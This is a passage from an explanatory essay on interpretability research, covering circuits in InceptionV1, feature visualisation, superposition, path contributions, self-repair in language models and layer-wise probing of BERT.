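The weight for car bodies is 0.5 everywhere. An upright car, seen from the side, produces these activations in the window and wheel units:

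$$A_{\text{window}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The body unit has an activation of 2 at each of the three middle positions. The car unit multiplies each activation by the weight at the same position and adds the results. The windows contribute 4, the wheels 4 and the body 3, so the car unit outputs 11. If the car is upside down, the windows and wheels contribute −4 each and the body still contributes 3. The total is −5, which the unit turns into zero.

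| Image | Windows | Wheels | Body | Output | Output without the negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Upright car with bicycles on the roof | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Overturned car | −4 | −4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Jumble with windows and wheels at both top and bottom | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The overturned car would score low even without the negative weights, because its windows and wheels would add nothing to the score. The negative weights matter more for the jumble, which would otherwise score as high as a real car. Liu and colleagues point out that the actual car unit's selectivity depends on subtraction as well as excitation.

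The label "car" leaves out this computation. Most photographs show cars the right way up, so a unit without the negative weights, or one that responded only to bodywork, could get the same label. The difference would matter to someone using the network to spot road accidents.

A more precise label, "upright car", would predict the low score for an overturned car, but not the effect of deleting the wheel unit. In the example, deleting it lowers the output for the plain upright car from 11 to 7 but leaves the output for the car with bicycles on its roof at 7. Predicting this requires knowing the weights and the positions of the wheels.

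The published weights are slightly simplified. Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a narrow intermediate stage that compresses the previous layer's output. Olah and colleagues multiplied together the weights into and out of this stage and displayed the result as a single grid. This ignores a step in between that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the grids are a good guide to what excites a unit but don't give its exact output.

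### Two routes to a dog's head

InceptionV1 also contains a longer circuit for dog heads, which runs across four layers. In three of them, separate units detect heads facing left and heads facing right. These units form two chains that inhibit each other at every step, and units at the end of the circuit respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, since the network could have simply detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They also note that some more direct connections to the final units bypass the two chains.

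"Dog head, facing either way" correctly describes the final units but doesn't reveal the separate chains, which the labels for the earlier units do reveal. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. Anyone who knew that unit's label would have expected this, so the result counts against the strong claim.

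### Rewriting the curve detectors by hand

Researchers have tested the curve detectors much more thoroughly than the car unit. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units really detect curves. Four concern the units' responses:

- Images optimised to excite a curve unit contain curves.
- The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves excite it only near that angle.
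- When the researchers rotate a photograph, the unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next angle takes over.

These arguments support the label. The other three concern the circuit: the unit's incoming weights, how later units use its output, and the version with handwritten weights.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the handwritten version. According to Olah's talk, a small computer program filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah says that this version has around 50,000 parameters and that the author set them without looking at the original network.

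The design starts with filters that respond to edges at a particular angle, then combines them into lines, crude curves and the final detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the outline of the shape. The ten curve detectors differ mainly in their angle, so the author could rotate one design to make the others. Shah estimates that such symmetry reduces the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50.

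Cammarata and colleagues compared the handwritten units with the learned ones on artificial curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way across a range of sizes and angles. But Shah notes that the handwritten version handled colours and textures less well than the original. The circuit description therefore captured how InceptionV1 builds the shape of a curve but missed something that keeps the learned units reliable on varied images. The comparison also covered only the units' responses, so it doesn't show how accurately InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the handwritten units in place.

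Even with these limits, this is the best evidence that a circuit description contains something a label lacks. A programmer who knew only that a unit "detects curves at 45 degrees" could build it in many ways, most of them unlike InceptionV1's. The result may not carry over to the car unit, though. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier article in the same series, calls curves a good test case because they are a small step from edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and because artificial curves are easy to generate. Cars are much harder to draw in every variation, and Olah and colleagues say several of their seven tests take a lot of effort for complex features.

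### Hand-picked circuits and misleading pictures

Researchers chose these circuits and interpreted them by eye, so the published examples may be unusually tidy. In his talk, Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. The share across the later layers, which include the car unit's, must have been below 30 percent.

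Olah and colleagues reply that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They accept that such claims cover only a small part of the network. To the complaint that their research is too qualitative, they answer that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. The comparison with cells gives no reason to believe any particular circuit, but the reply about falsifiability is good where somebody has tested the circuit. Researchers have done this by deleting the head-and-neck unit and by writing curve detectors by hand, but for the car unit Olah and colleagues offer only the weights.

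Automatic methods avoid choosing circuits by hand. Andrade (2025) pruned a network separately for each category, keeping only the connections needed to preserve most of its accuracy on that category. On new images, the remaining circuits averaged 90.9 percent of the full network's accuracy. This suggests that small circuits for categories are not a product of researchers' selective reading of the network, but pruning does not reveal what each part of a circuit does.

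A more serious objection concerns *feature visualisation*, which researchers use to name many of the units in a circuit. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a chosen unit's activation, and the researcher names the unit after what appears in the picture. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that this picture can be unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

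They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from these synthetic images with 99.49 percent accuracy. They then added a unit that copied a feather detector when the input was a photograph and a doughnut detector when it was synthetic. This unit responded to photographs of feathers, but visualising it produced a doughnut. When they manipulated the entire last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method, which needed no classifier, made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical without changing that network's accuracy.

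The tricks show only that such a mismatch is possible, since nobody had tampered with the network that Olah and colleagues studied. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ordinary InceptionV1. They visualised units in the last layer, each of which stands for one class, and fed the resulting images back into the network. In the first two-thirds of the layers, activations for a synthetic "cat" were about as dissimilar to those for cat photographs as activations for photographs of other things were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

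This is a bigger problem for understanding composition across depth than a wrong name would be. A visualisation can suggest the right name for the last unit, yet excite it through earlier units that contribute little when the input is a photograph of the same class. Someone who inferred from the picture which parts the network uses to build a cat could then get the parts wrong. But the test covered only units in the last layer, so it doesn't show that "car" is the wrong label for the unit in mixed4c.

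Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no method of interpreting such pictures is reliable for every possible network. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never off by more than 5. Knowing which images produce the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee a better prediction for the rest, because many different functions share the same two extremes. This is a worst-case result, and the activations of trained units may be much easier to predict.

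Olah and colleagues had already recommended using more than one kind of evidence. In their view, a visualisation shows what causes a unit to respond, because the program added everything in the picture to make the unit respond, and photographs show what the unit responds to in practice. Geirhos and colleagues give largely the same practical advice. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with real images. Combining methods makes the label more reliable but helps less with tracing the route through the earlier layers, for which the weights and the deletion experiments are better evidence.

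A weight also describes only one step, which is why Liu and colleagues consider links between neighbouring layers insufficient. Olah and colleagues hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about the whole model into statements about circuits. The handwritten curve detectors make some progress towards this by reproducing a chain of five layers, but that chain ends well before the output. The car circuit covers a single step, and the next step is much harder to follow.

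### Where the car feature goes next

Olah and colleagues found that, in the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than giving it another dedicated unit. This is an example of superposition, the storage of more features than there are units. The researchers suggest that this saves units for more important tasks, and that later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

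Suppose one unit has an activation of 3 for terriers, another has an activation of 3 for poodles, and both have an activation of 2 for cars. A later unit adds the two activations, subtracts 3 and replaces any negative result with zero. It outputs 0 for a terrier or a poodle alone and 1 for a car, so it detects cars even though neither earlier unit is a car detector. Its output is wrong only when a terrier and a poodle appear together, which gives 3.

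An analyst who labelled the two earlier units by their strongest responses would call them "terrier" and "poodle". Deleting the poodle unit harms the recognition of poodles, but it also stops the later unit from responding to cars, because 2 − 3 is negative. The labels give no reason to expect this second effect. Similarly, someone who followed the labels from layer to layer in InceptionV1 would wrongly conclude that the network stops using the car feature after mixed4c, because the word "car" disappears from the labels there.

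The strong claim has support here, because the labels lead to false predictions. The problem superposition causes gets worse with every layer, although superposition itself does not depend on depth. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections that one cannot consider separately. A third such unit in the chain would bring the number of combinations to 125.

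Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried to recover spread-out features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature for the given input, and $b$ is a constant. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to curves at two very different angles. Gorton found that the autoencoder split this unit mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover feature that responds to both angles. The leftover feature shrank when she trained the autoencoder to use its features more sparingly, so it was probably a by-product of the method.

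Gorton also found curve detectors that no single unit represents. Some of them fill gaps in orientation between the known curve units, although Olah and colleagues had written that those units together cover every orientation. So even for the best-studied family of units in the network, a list of units leaves out some of the features.

Gorton describes her results as an early report based on examples, and they cover only the first five layers, well before the car feature spreads out. If the method works as well in later layers, researchers could attach the label "car" to a direction instead of a unit and track the feature after mixed4c. This would prevent the false predictions about dog units, but the label still wouldn't explain why an overturned car scores low.

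## Units whose effects cancel or are compensated further on

A unit in a network's last hidden layer has one route to each output. If another layer is added between them, the unit has as many routes to each output as the new layer has units. Some routes can raise the output while others lower it, so a unit may respond strongly to an image and still make almost no difference to the answer. Later layers can also compensate when an earlier part is missing. In both cases, the unit's effect depends on later layers, which a concept label doesn't describe.

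### The contribution of a path

Liu and colleagues measure these routes one at a time. They start from Integrated Gradients, a standard method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The method compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and moves from one to the other in a straight line. The number $\alpha$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The share of input $i$ is its total change multiplied by its average effect on the output along the way:

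$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These shares add up exactly to $\Delta y$, the difference between the network's outputs for $x$ and for the baseline.

By the chain rule of calculus, the derivative in this formula is a sum over all the chains of units that connect the input to the output. Each chain adds the product of the derivatives along its links. Liu and colleagues write out the sum and keep every term separate. If $A^l$ is the activation of the path's unit in layer $l$, the contribution of path $p$ is

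$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{\partial A^0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

This only rearranges a sum, so the contributions of all paths through a unit still add up to the unit's contribution, and the contributions of all units in a layer still add up to $\Delta y$. Lu and colleagues used the same formula in 2020 to study how a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Liu and colleagues add a proof that the totals match at every level, which lets them compare the amount of cancellation between units with the amount between paths. They also add an efficient search for the strongest paths.

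### An active unit that contributes nothing

Their toy network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, a middle unit $c = a \times b$, and the output $d = a + b - c$. The unit $a$ therefore affects $d$ directly and also through $c$. With a baseline of zero, both inputs grow together, reaching $\alpha a$ and $\alpha b$ at stage $\alpha$. The direct path has a derivative of 1 throughout, so it contributes $a$. On the other path, $c$ changes with $a$ at the rate $\alpha b$, and $d$ changes with $c$ at the rate −1:

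$$C_{a \to c \to d} = \int_0^1 (-1)(\alpha b)\, a \, d\alpha = -\frac{ab}{2}$$

The product depends equally on $a$ and $b$, so the path from $b$ through $c$ receives the other half.

Suppose $a = -1$ and $b = 2$. The output is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. The direct path from $a$ contributes −1 and the path through $c$ contributes +1, so $a$ contributes 0 in total although it is active. The two paths from $b$ contribute 2 and 1, which add up to the whole output. Yet setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2, because this removes the entire product, not just the half credited to $a$. Setting $b$ to zero lowers the output by 4. The two ablation effects add up to 5, which is more than the output.

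The same formulas give these results for other values of $b$, with $a$ still at −1:

| $b$ | Output $d$ | Direct path from $a$ | Path from $a$ through $c$ | Contribution of $a$ | Change in $d$ after setting $a$ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 7 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −3 |

Contribution makes $a$ look unimportant when $b$ is 2, and ablation makes it look unimportant when $b$ is 1. Both results are correct, because contribution divides the actual output among the parts of the network, while ablation compares that output with the output of an altered network. The contribution of $a$ changes sign down the table because the direct path always lowers the output by 1, while the path through $c$ raises it by more as $b$ grows.

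### Cancellation in trained networks

To test whether this happens in practice, Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on the MNIST handwritten digits. They looked for a unit in the first hidden layer that was often active and mattered for some answers, but whose activity was a poor guide to its contribution. The unit they picked was active on 561 of 1,012 images of a 3, yet on average it added almost nothing to the score for "3".

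128 × 128 = 16,384 paths lead from this unit through the next two layers to the score for "3". Many of these paths were strong, but some raised the score and others lowered it, so their effects almost cancelled. Their positive and negative totals were similar in size to those for "9", whose score the unit clearly raised, and "8", whose score it clearly lowered.

Liu and colleagues had deliberately picked a unit of this kind, so they repeated the analysis for the whole layer and every combination of digit shown and digit scored. They divided the combined size of a unit's positive and negative effects by its net effect. This ratio was about three times as large when they separated effects by path as when they separated them only by connection to the next layer. Networks trained from three different random starts gave nearly the same results. Some other units contributed little because all their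 paths were weak.

Ablation would not have revealed the opposing paths either. When Liu and colleagues replaced the signal along all 16,384 paths with its value for a black image, the scores changed by about as much as predicted from the net contribution. Both measures correctly show that the unit hardly matters for "3", but not that this is because the effects of its paths cancel.

The example from Liu and colleagues shows why it is risky to assume, as is common, that a feature helped produce the answer because a unit that detects it is active on the image. They gave the unit no concept label, so the example does not show a label leading to a false prediction. Depth matters because a unit in the last hidden layer has only one connection to each score, so it cannot have separate effects on that score that cancel.

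The researchers also studied a model of the mouse retina that predicts how ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to a film of natural scenes. The model has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, so 256 paths lead to each cell. In the cell they examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. The inhibitory paths became active just as excitation peaked, which suggests that inhibition sharpens the cell's burst of activity.

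At that peak, Liu and colleagues calculated the cell's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark to which its response was most sensitive. The sum of the patterns for three of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.95 with it. This result comes from one cell at one moment, but cancellation occurred in all 36 cells. In the median cell, the combined size of the positive and negative contributions was 6.2 times the net output. These results describe the model, whose predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, partly because the recordings were noisy.

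A third experiment used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them in successive blocks. Each block contains *attention heads*, which move information between patches, and adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. A path can go through a head in a given block or bypass the heads along the stream. Liu and colleagues compared these routes for pairs of blocks. For blocks 1 and 5, the positive and negative contributions of paths through a head in both blocks largely cancelled. The pattern of contributions between heads sometimes changed sign from one picture of a pill bottle to another. For blocks 1 and 10, almost all of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads in both blocks. The researchers do not claim that the patterns have a meaning people could name.

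### Contributions within one layer

A simpler approach is to measure the contributions of units within each layer, which amounts to adding up all the paths through each unit. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* did this for ResNet-50 on 50,000 photographs. In every layer it studied, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations. Many channels evidently respond to an image but have little effect on the decision.

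Since a channel covers every position in the image, it can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this relation weakened in later layers. The researchers suggest that neighbouring parts of an image often have similar edges and textures, and that early channels need both positive and negative effects to remove the overlap.

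They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together. Removing 2 percent of a layer's channels, chosen from two such groups, greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widow spiders and had little effect on other classes. Groups based on activations were less effective. Contributions within a layer therefore help predict the effects of removing channels, even without tracing paths. But they can't distinguish a unit with only weak effects from one whose strong effects cancel. Telling these apart requires following the unit's paths further.

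### Limits of measuring paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Liu and colleagues avoid listing them all by calculating an upper limit for each partial path and extending the most promising one first. This search took 11 minutes on a laptop to find the 100,000 strongest paths in their twelve-layer network. But nobody has shown that it remains fast in much deeper networks, and memory is a problem in wider ones. Storing the derivatives between just one pair of layers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, would take 2.5 terabytes.

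A description in terms of paths can also be very long. In the digit classifier, fewer than 0.1 percent of paths account for half the output, compared with nearly 10 percent of the units in a layer. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1 percent of them is 1.6 million, whereas 10 percent of a layer is only 13 units.

The results also depend on the baseline. Liu and colleagues compared black, grey and white images and the average digit as baselines. The silent unit's positive and negative totals changed little and its net contribution varied somewhat, but on a few images nearly all its paths changed sign. Suppose the unit's activation is 0 for a black image, 0.2 for the input digit and 0.5 for a grey image. Its activation rises from black to the digit but falls from grey to the digit, so every effect that follows is reversed.

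Path contributions supplement concept labels but don't replace them, because a path, such as a chain of three numbered units, means nothing to a person until somebody works out what the units respond to.

### Backup heads in a language model

Path contributions describe a network as it normally runs, whereas ablation changes the network. In language models, later layers often compensate for the change, which hides the damage.

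Most current language models are transformers. They process text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate residual stream for each one. Attention heads copy information between tokens, while MLP layers, which are layers of ordinary units, process each token separately. At the end, the model turns the stream into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate each part's *direct effect*, the amount it adds to a logit by itself. The *total effect* of an ablation also includes the changes it causes in later parts.

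Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, analysed how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred it to "John" in 99.3 percent of examples. They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which works in three main steps:

- Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
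- Heads in later layers use this signal to steer attention away from "John".
- *Name movers*, in layers near the end, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The researchers found these connections using *path patching*. They ran the model on a sentence with different names, inserted one head's output from that run into the original run along selected routes, and measured the effect on the answer. They also tested whether the name movers copy names by applying each head's copying step to a single name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

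Two more heads counteract the name movers by attending to the same names and lowering those names' scores, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model would otherwise be confident and wrong. The circuit thus contains opposing effects, as the car unit in InceptionV1 does, and the model's preference for "Mary" is their net result.

Surprisingly, a group of heads called *backup name movers* did not normally copy the name in these sentences but began to do so when the researchers ablated the regular name movers. Someone who studied only the intact model would miss this ability, and someone who saw only that the ablated model still got the answer might conclude that the regular name movers weren't important.

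### How much later layers restore

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To ablate an attention layer, they replaced its output with outputs from other prompts. In most layers and prompts, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, because the damage could spread to later layers.

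McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer in two ways. First, another attention layer contributed more to the correct answer. For example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Second, the later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score (its logit), lowered it less once the ablated layer no longer raised it. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If an attention layer directly adds 2 points to the correct answer's logit, ablating it would then lower that logit by only about 0.6.

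Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which trains a network to work with units missing. McGrath and colleagues observed the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

They also describe two extreme cases that ablation cannot tell apart. Suppose an early part adds 3 to the output. In the first case, a later part always subtracts whatever the early part adds, so the output is 0 with or without the early part. In the second, the later part does nothing while the early part works but adds 3 when it is missing, so the output is 3 either way. Ablating the early part changes the output in neither case, but the early part has no net effect in the first case and normally supplies the entire output in the second.

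Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text. They define *self-repair* as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

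They found self-repair in many heads of the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the later parts overcompensated, and the model did better without the head than with it. Hu and colleagues cite this variation as evidence that an ablation measures both the removed part and the response of the rest of the system.

### What causes self-repair

Some self-repair comes from a simple rescaling step. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes this number smaller, say $S'$, and so amplifies everything that remains. If no other part reacts, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit changes by

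$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. An amplification of 2 percent has hidden more than half the head's effect, although no later head or unit has taken over its job. Across the models, this step made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication because self-repair is so variable.

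Another cause is that some later units stop counteracting the head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and later units respond by subtracting $0.7x$, the net effect is $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so ablation shows a loss of $0.3x$ even though the head's direct effect was $x$. A few units often did much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the unit that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases tested. But the units involved changed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no unit was among the ten strongest for more than 16 percent of tokens, so labelling particular units as repairers would have been misleading.

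Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, in which each layer's role is to improve a draft of the answer held in the stream. A signal in the stream marks a task as unfinished, and the first head able to do the task removes the signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head does the task. In support, they report that backup name movers, which were labeled "backup" based on one narrow kind of sentence, also copy names in ordinary text without ablation. These heads also began to copy names when the researchers gave them the version of the stream that the regular name movers read. But the explanation does not seem to fit every head, since some with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't appear to have substitutes.

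### What an ablation can still show

A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a part normally does little. McGrath and colleagues raise this concern about earlier deletion studies, including one by Morcos and colleagues, which measured total effects without checking how later layers responded. They also suggest that the more important parts of a network may be more robust to ablation.

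The name movers are a fair test of the strong claim about concept labels. Their label describes what they do, and a separate test of copying supported it. The false prediction comes from also assuming that the rest of the network will behave as before. In a transformer, this assumption fails largely because later layers take the output of earlier ones as input, so the failure does depend on depth. The rescaling step is an exception, since it could have the same effect after a single hidden layer.

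Ablation remains useful for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda note that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when later layers hide some of their effect. Parts of borderline importance may be wrongly included or left out. To reduce the distortion, Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the rescaling step fixed, or replacing a part's output with its output on other text instead of with zero, because zero disturbs the stream more. Even then, it isn't clear what the "true effect" of a perfectly compensated part would be, since its direct and total effects are both real and can differ greatly.

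### Layers that reverse part of the previous layer's output

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. If two layers' outputs are equally large, a value of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

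The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued, so the network's design alone does not produce it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. They suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. If so, the next layer may partly remove a feature that an analyst has correctly labeled in one layer's output, before most of the network can use it.

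But this can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model family with the backup name movers.

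## Grammar and meaning assigned to layers: the BERT pipeline and its critics

Researchers also attach concepts to whole layers, most famously in the language model BERT. Older programs for analysing language often worked as a pipeline. One component marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, another worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones established who did what to whom. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that these kinds of information become available in BERT's layers in much the same order. Critics have since questioned both the order and what it reveals about BERT's computation.

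### How a task gets its layer

Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks in which a probe labels one or two stretches of a sentence. The simplest is to name a word's part of speech. Five others are to identify phrases (constituents), grammatical links such as the one between subject and verb (dependencies), names of people, places and organisations (entities), the parts that participants play in an event (semantic roles) and expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). The last two concern finer properties of the participants and the relation between two nouns. BERT's weights stay fixed, and the probe receives only BERT's vectors for the words it has to label, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must have come through BERT.

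The first of their two measures lets the probe choose among the layers. Its input for word $i$ is a weighted sum of that word's vectors,

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)}\, \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, and the *mixing weights* $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1. Layer 0 holds the word's vector before any context has influenced it. The probe learns the weights together with the task, and their centre of gravity, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, gives the task a position.

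The second measure comes from a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in the score when layer $\ell$ is added, the *expected layer* is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Here are invented scores for two tasks in a network with four layers:

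| Layers the probe can see | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 60 | 80 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Task B | 50 | 52 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 2.8 |

For task A the improvements are 20, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 30. Multiplying each by its layer gives 20 + 12 + 9 + 4 = 45, and 45/30 is 1.5. Task A therefore counts as earlier, although its score is still rising at layer 4. The measure excludes everything the probe gets right at layer 0 and everything it never gets right. For parts of speech, 89 percent of the tags that Tenney and colleagues examined were already correct at layer 0, so the task's place in the order depends on the small remainder.

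### The order, and sentences that depart from it

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures placed parts of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order at about the same relative depths, so a label such as "syntax is in layer 4" would not fit both versions.

The two measures agreed much less about where the information was. Most of the improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think probes can classify many easy cases from shallow statistics in the early layers, while harder cases need more layers. For the two tasks on participants' properties and relations between nouns, the weights were close to uniform. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have their centre of gravity at layer 12, so a position in the middle can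 mean that the information is spread across all the layers.

Individual sentences often depart from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", for example, "toronto" means a sports team. On a poster about the work, Tenney and colleagues report that by layer 2 or 3 the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, but that they changed its label from a place to an organisation only over layers 3 to 7. In a pipeline, entities would come before semantic roles. The researchers suggest that the role helped to correct the entity, which would be a case of one concept building on another. But they inferred this from the timing alone, and they deliberately looked for ambiguous sentences, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are.

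Tenney et al. (2019) note that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how BERT uses it, and that failing to find one does not prove it is absent.

### One network, 196 rankings

Some tasks may be assigned to later layers only because their test examples are harder. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings but challenged the explanation. They examined context length, the distance between the first and last words that an example involves. A name usually spans a few words, while two mentions of the same person can be far apart. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between nouns, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

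This can reverse a comparison, as some invented numbers show. For simplicity, the overall figure here is a plain average:

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 5 | 90% | 4.7 |
| Entities | 3 | 6 | 10% | 3.3 |

Dependencies come a layer earlier than entities at either length, but later when the two lengths are combined. Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every length range, but the order reversed when they compared long dependencies with short entities. For this pair, comparing examples of similar length supports the traditional pipeline's order.

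Other pairs were less stable. Giving two tasks the same mix of lengths made the gap between them more than 50 times larger for one pair and 86 percent smaller for another. Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by choosing the mix for each task separately.

That number is less damaging to the pipeline than it sounds, because seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways and the data still exclude about 96 percent of them. Some of the 196 also require mixes that ordinary text would hardly contain, and parts of speech, which came first in the original study, was not among the seven tasks. But the result does show that a published ranking partly describes the test sentences. Better test sets could fix this problem, which has nothing to do with composition across depth.

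### Where information first appears

A layer can score well on a probe because it added something or because it passed on what earlier layers had found. To separate the two, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured how much each layer adds to the one before:

$$\text{gain}_i = \text{Acc}\big([h_i; h_{i-1}]\big) - \text{Acc}\big(h_{i-1}\big)$$

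The first term is the accuracy of a probe given layers $i$ and $i-1$ side by side, and the second is its accuracy given layer $i-1$ alone.

They compared two pairs of tasks, each with an easier and a supposedly harder member. In the first pair, the probe had to identify a word's part of speech, either when it was the usual one for that word or when it was not, as when "book" is a verb. In the second, the probe had to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically (its parent), or the parent's own parent. These are the averages over seven BERT models, each trained on a different language:

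| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 |

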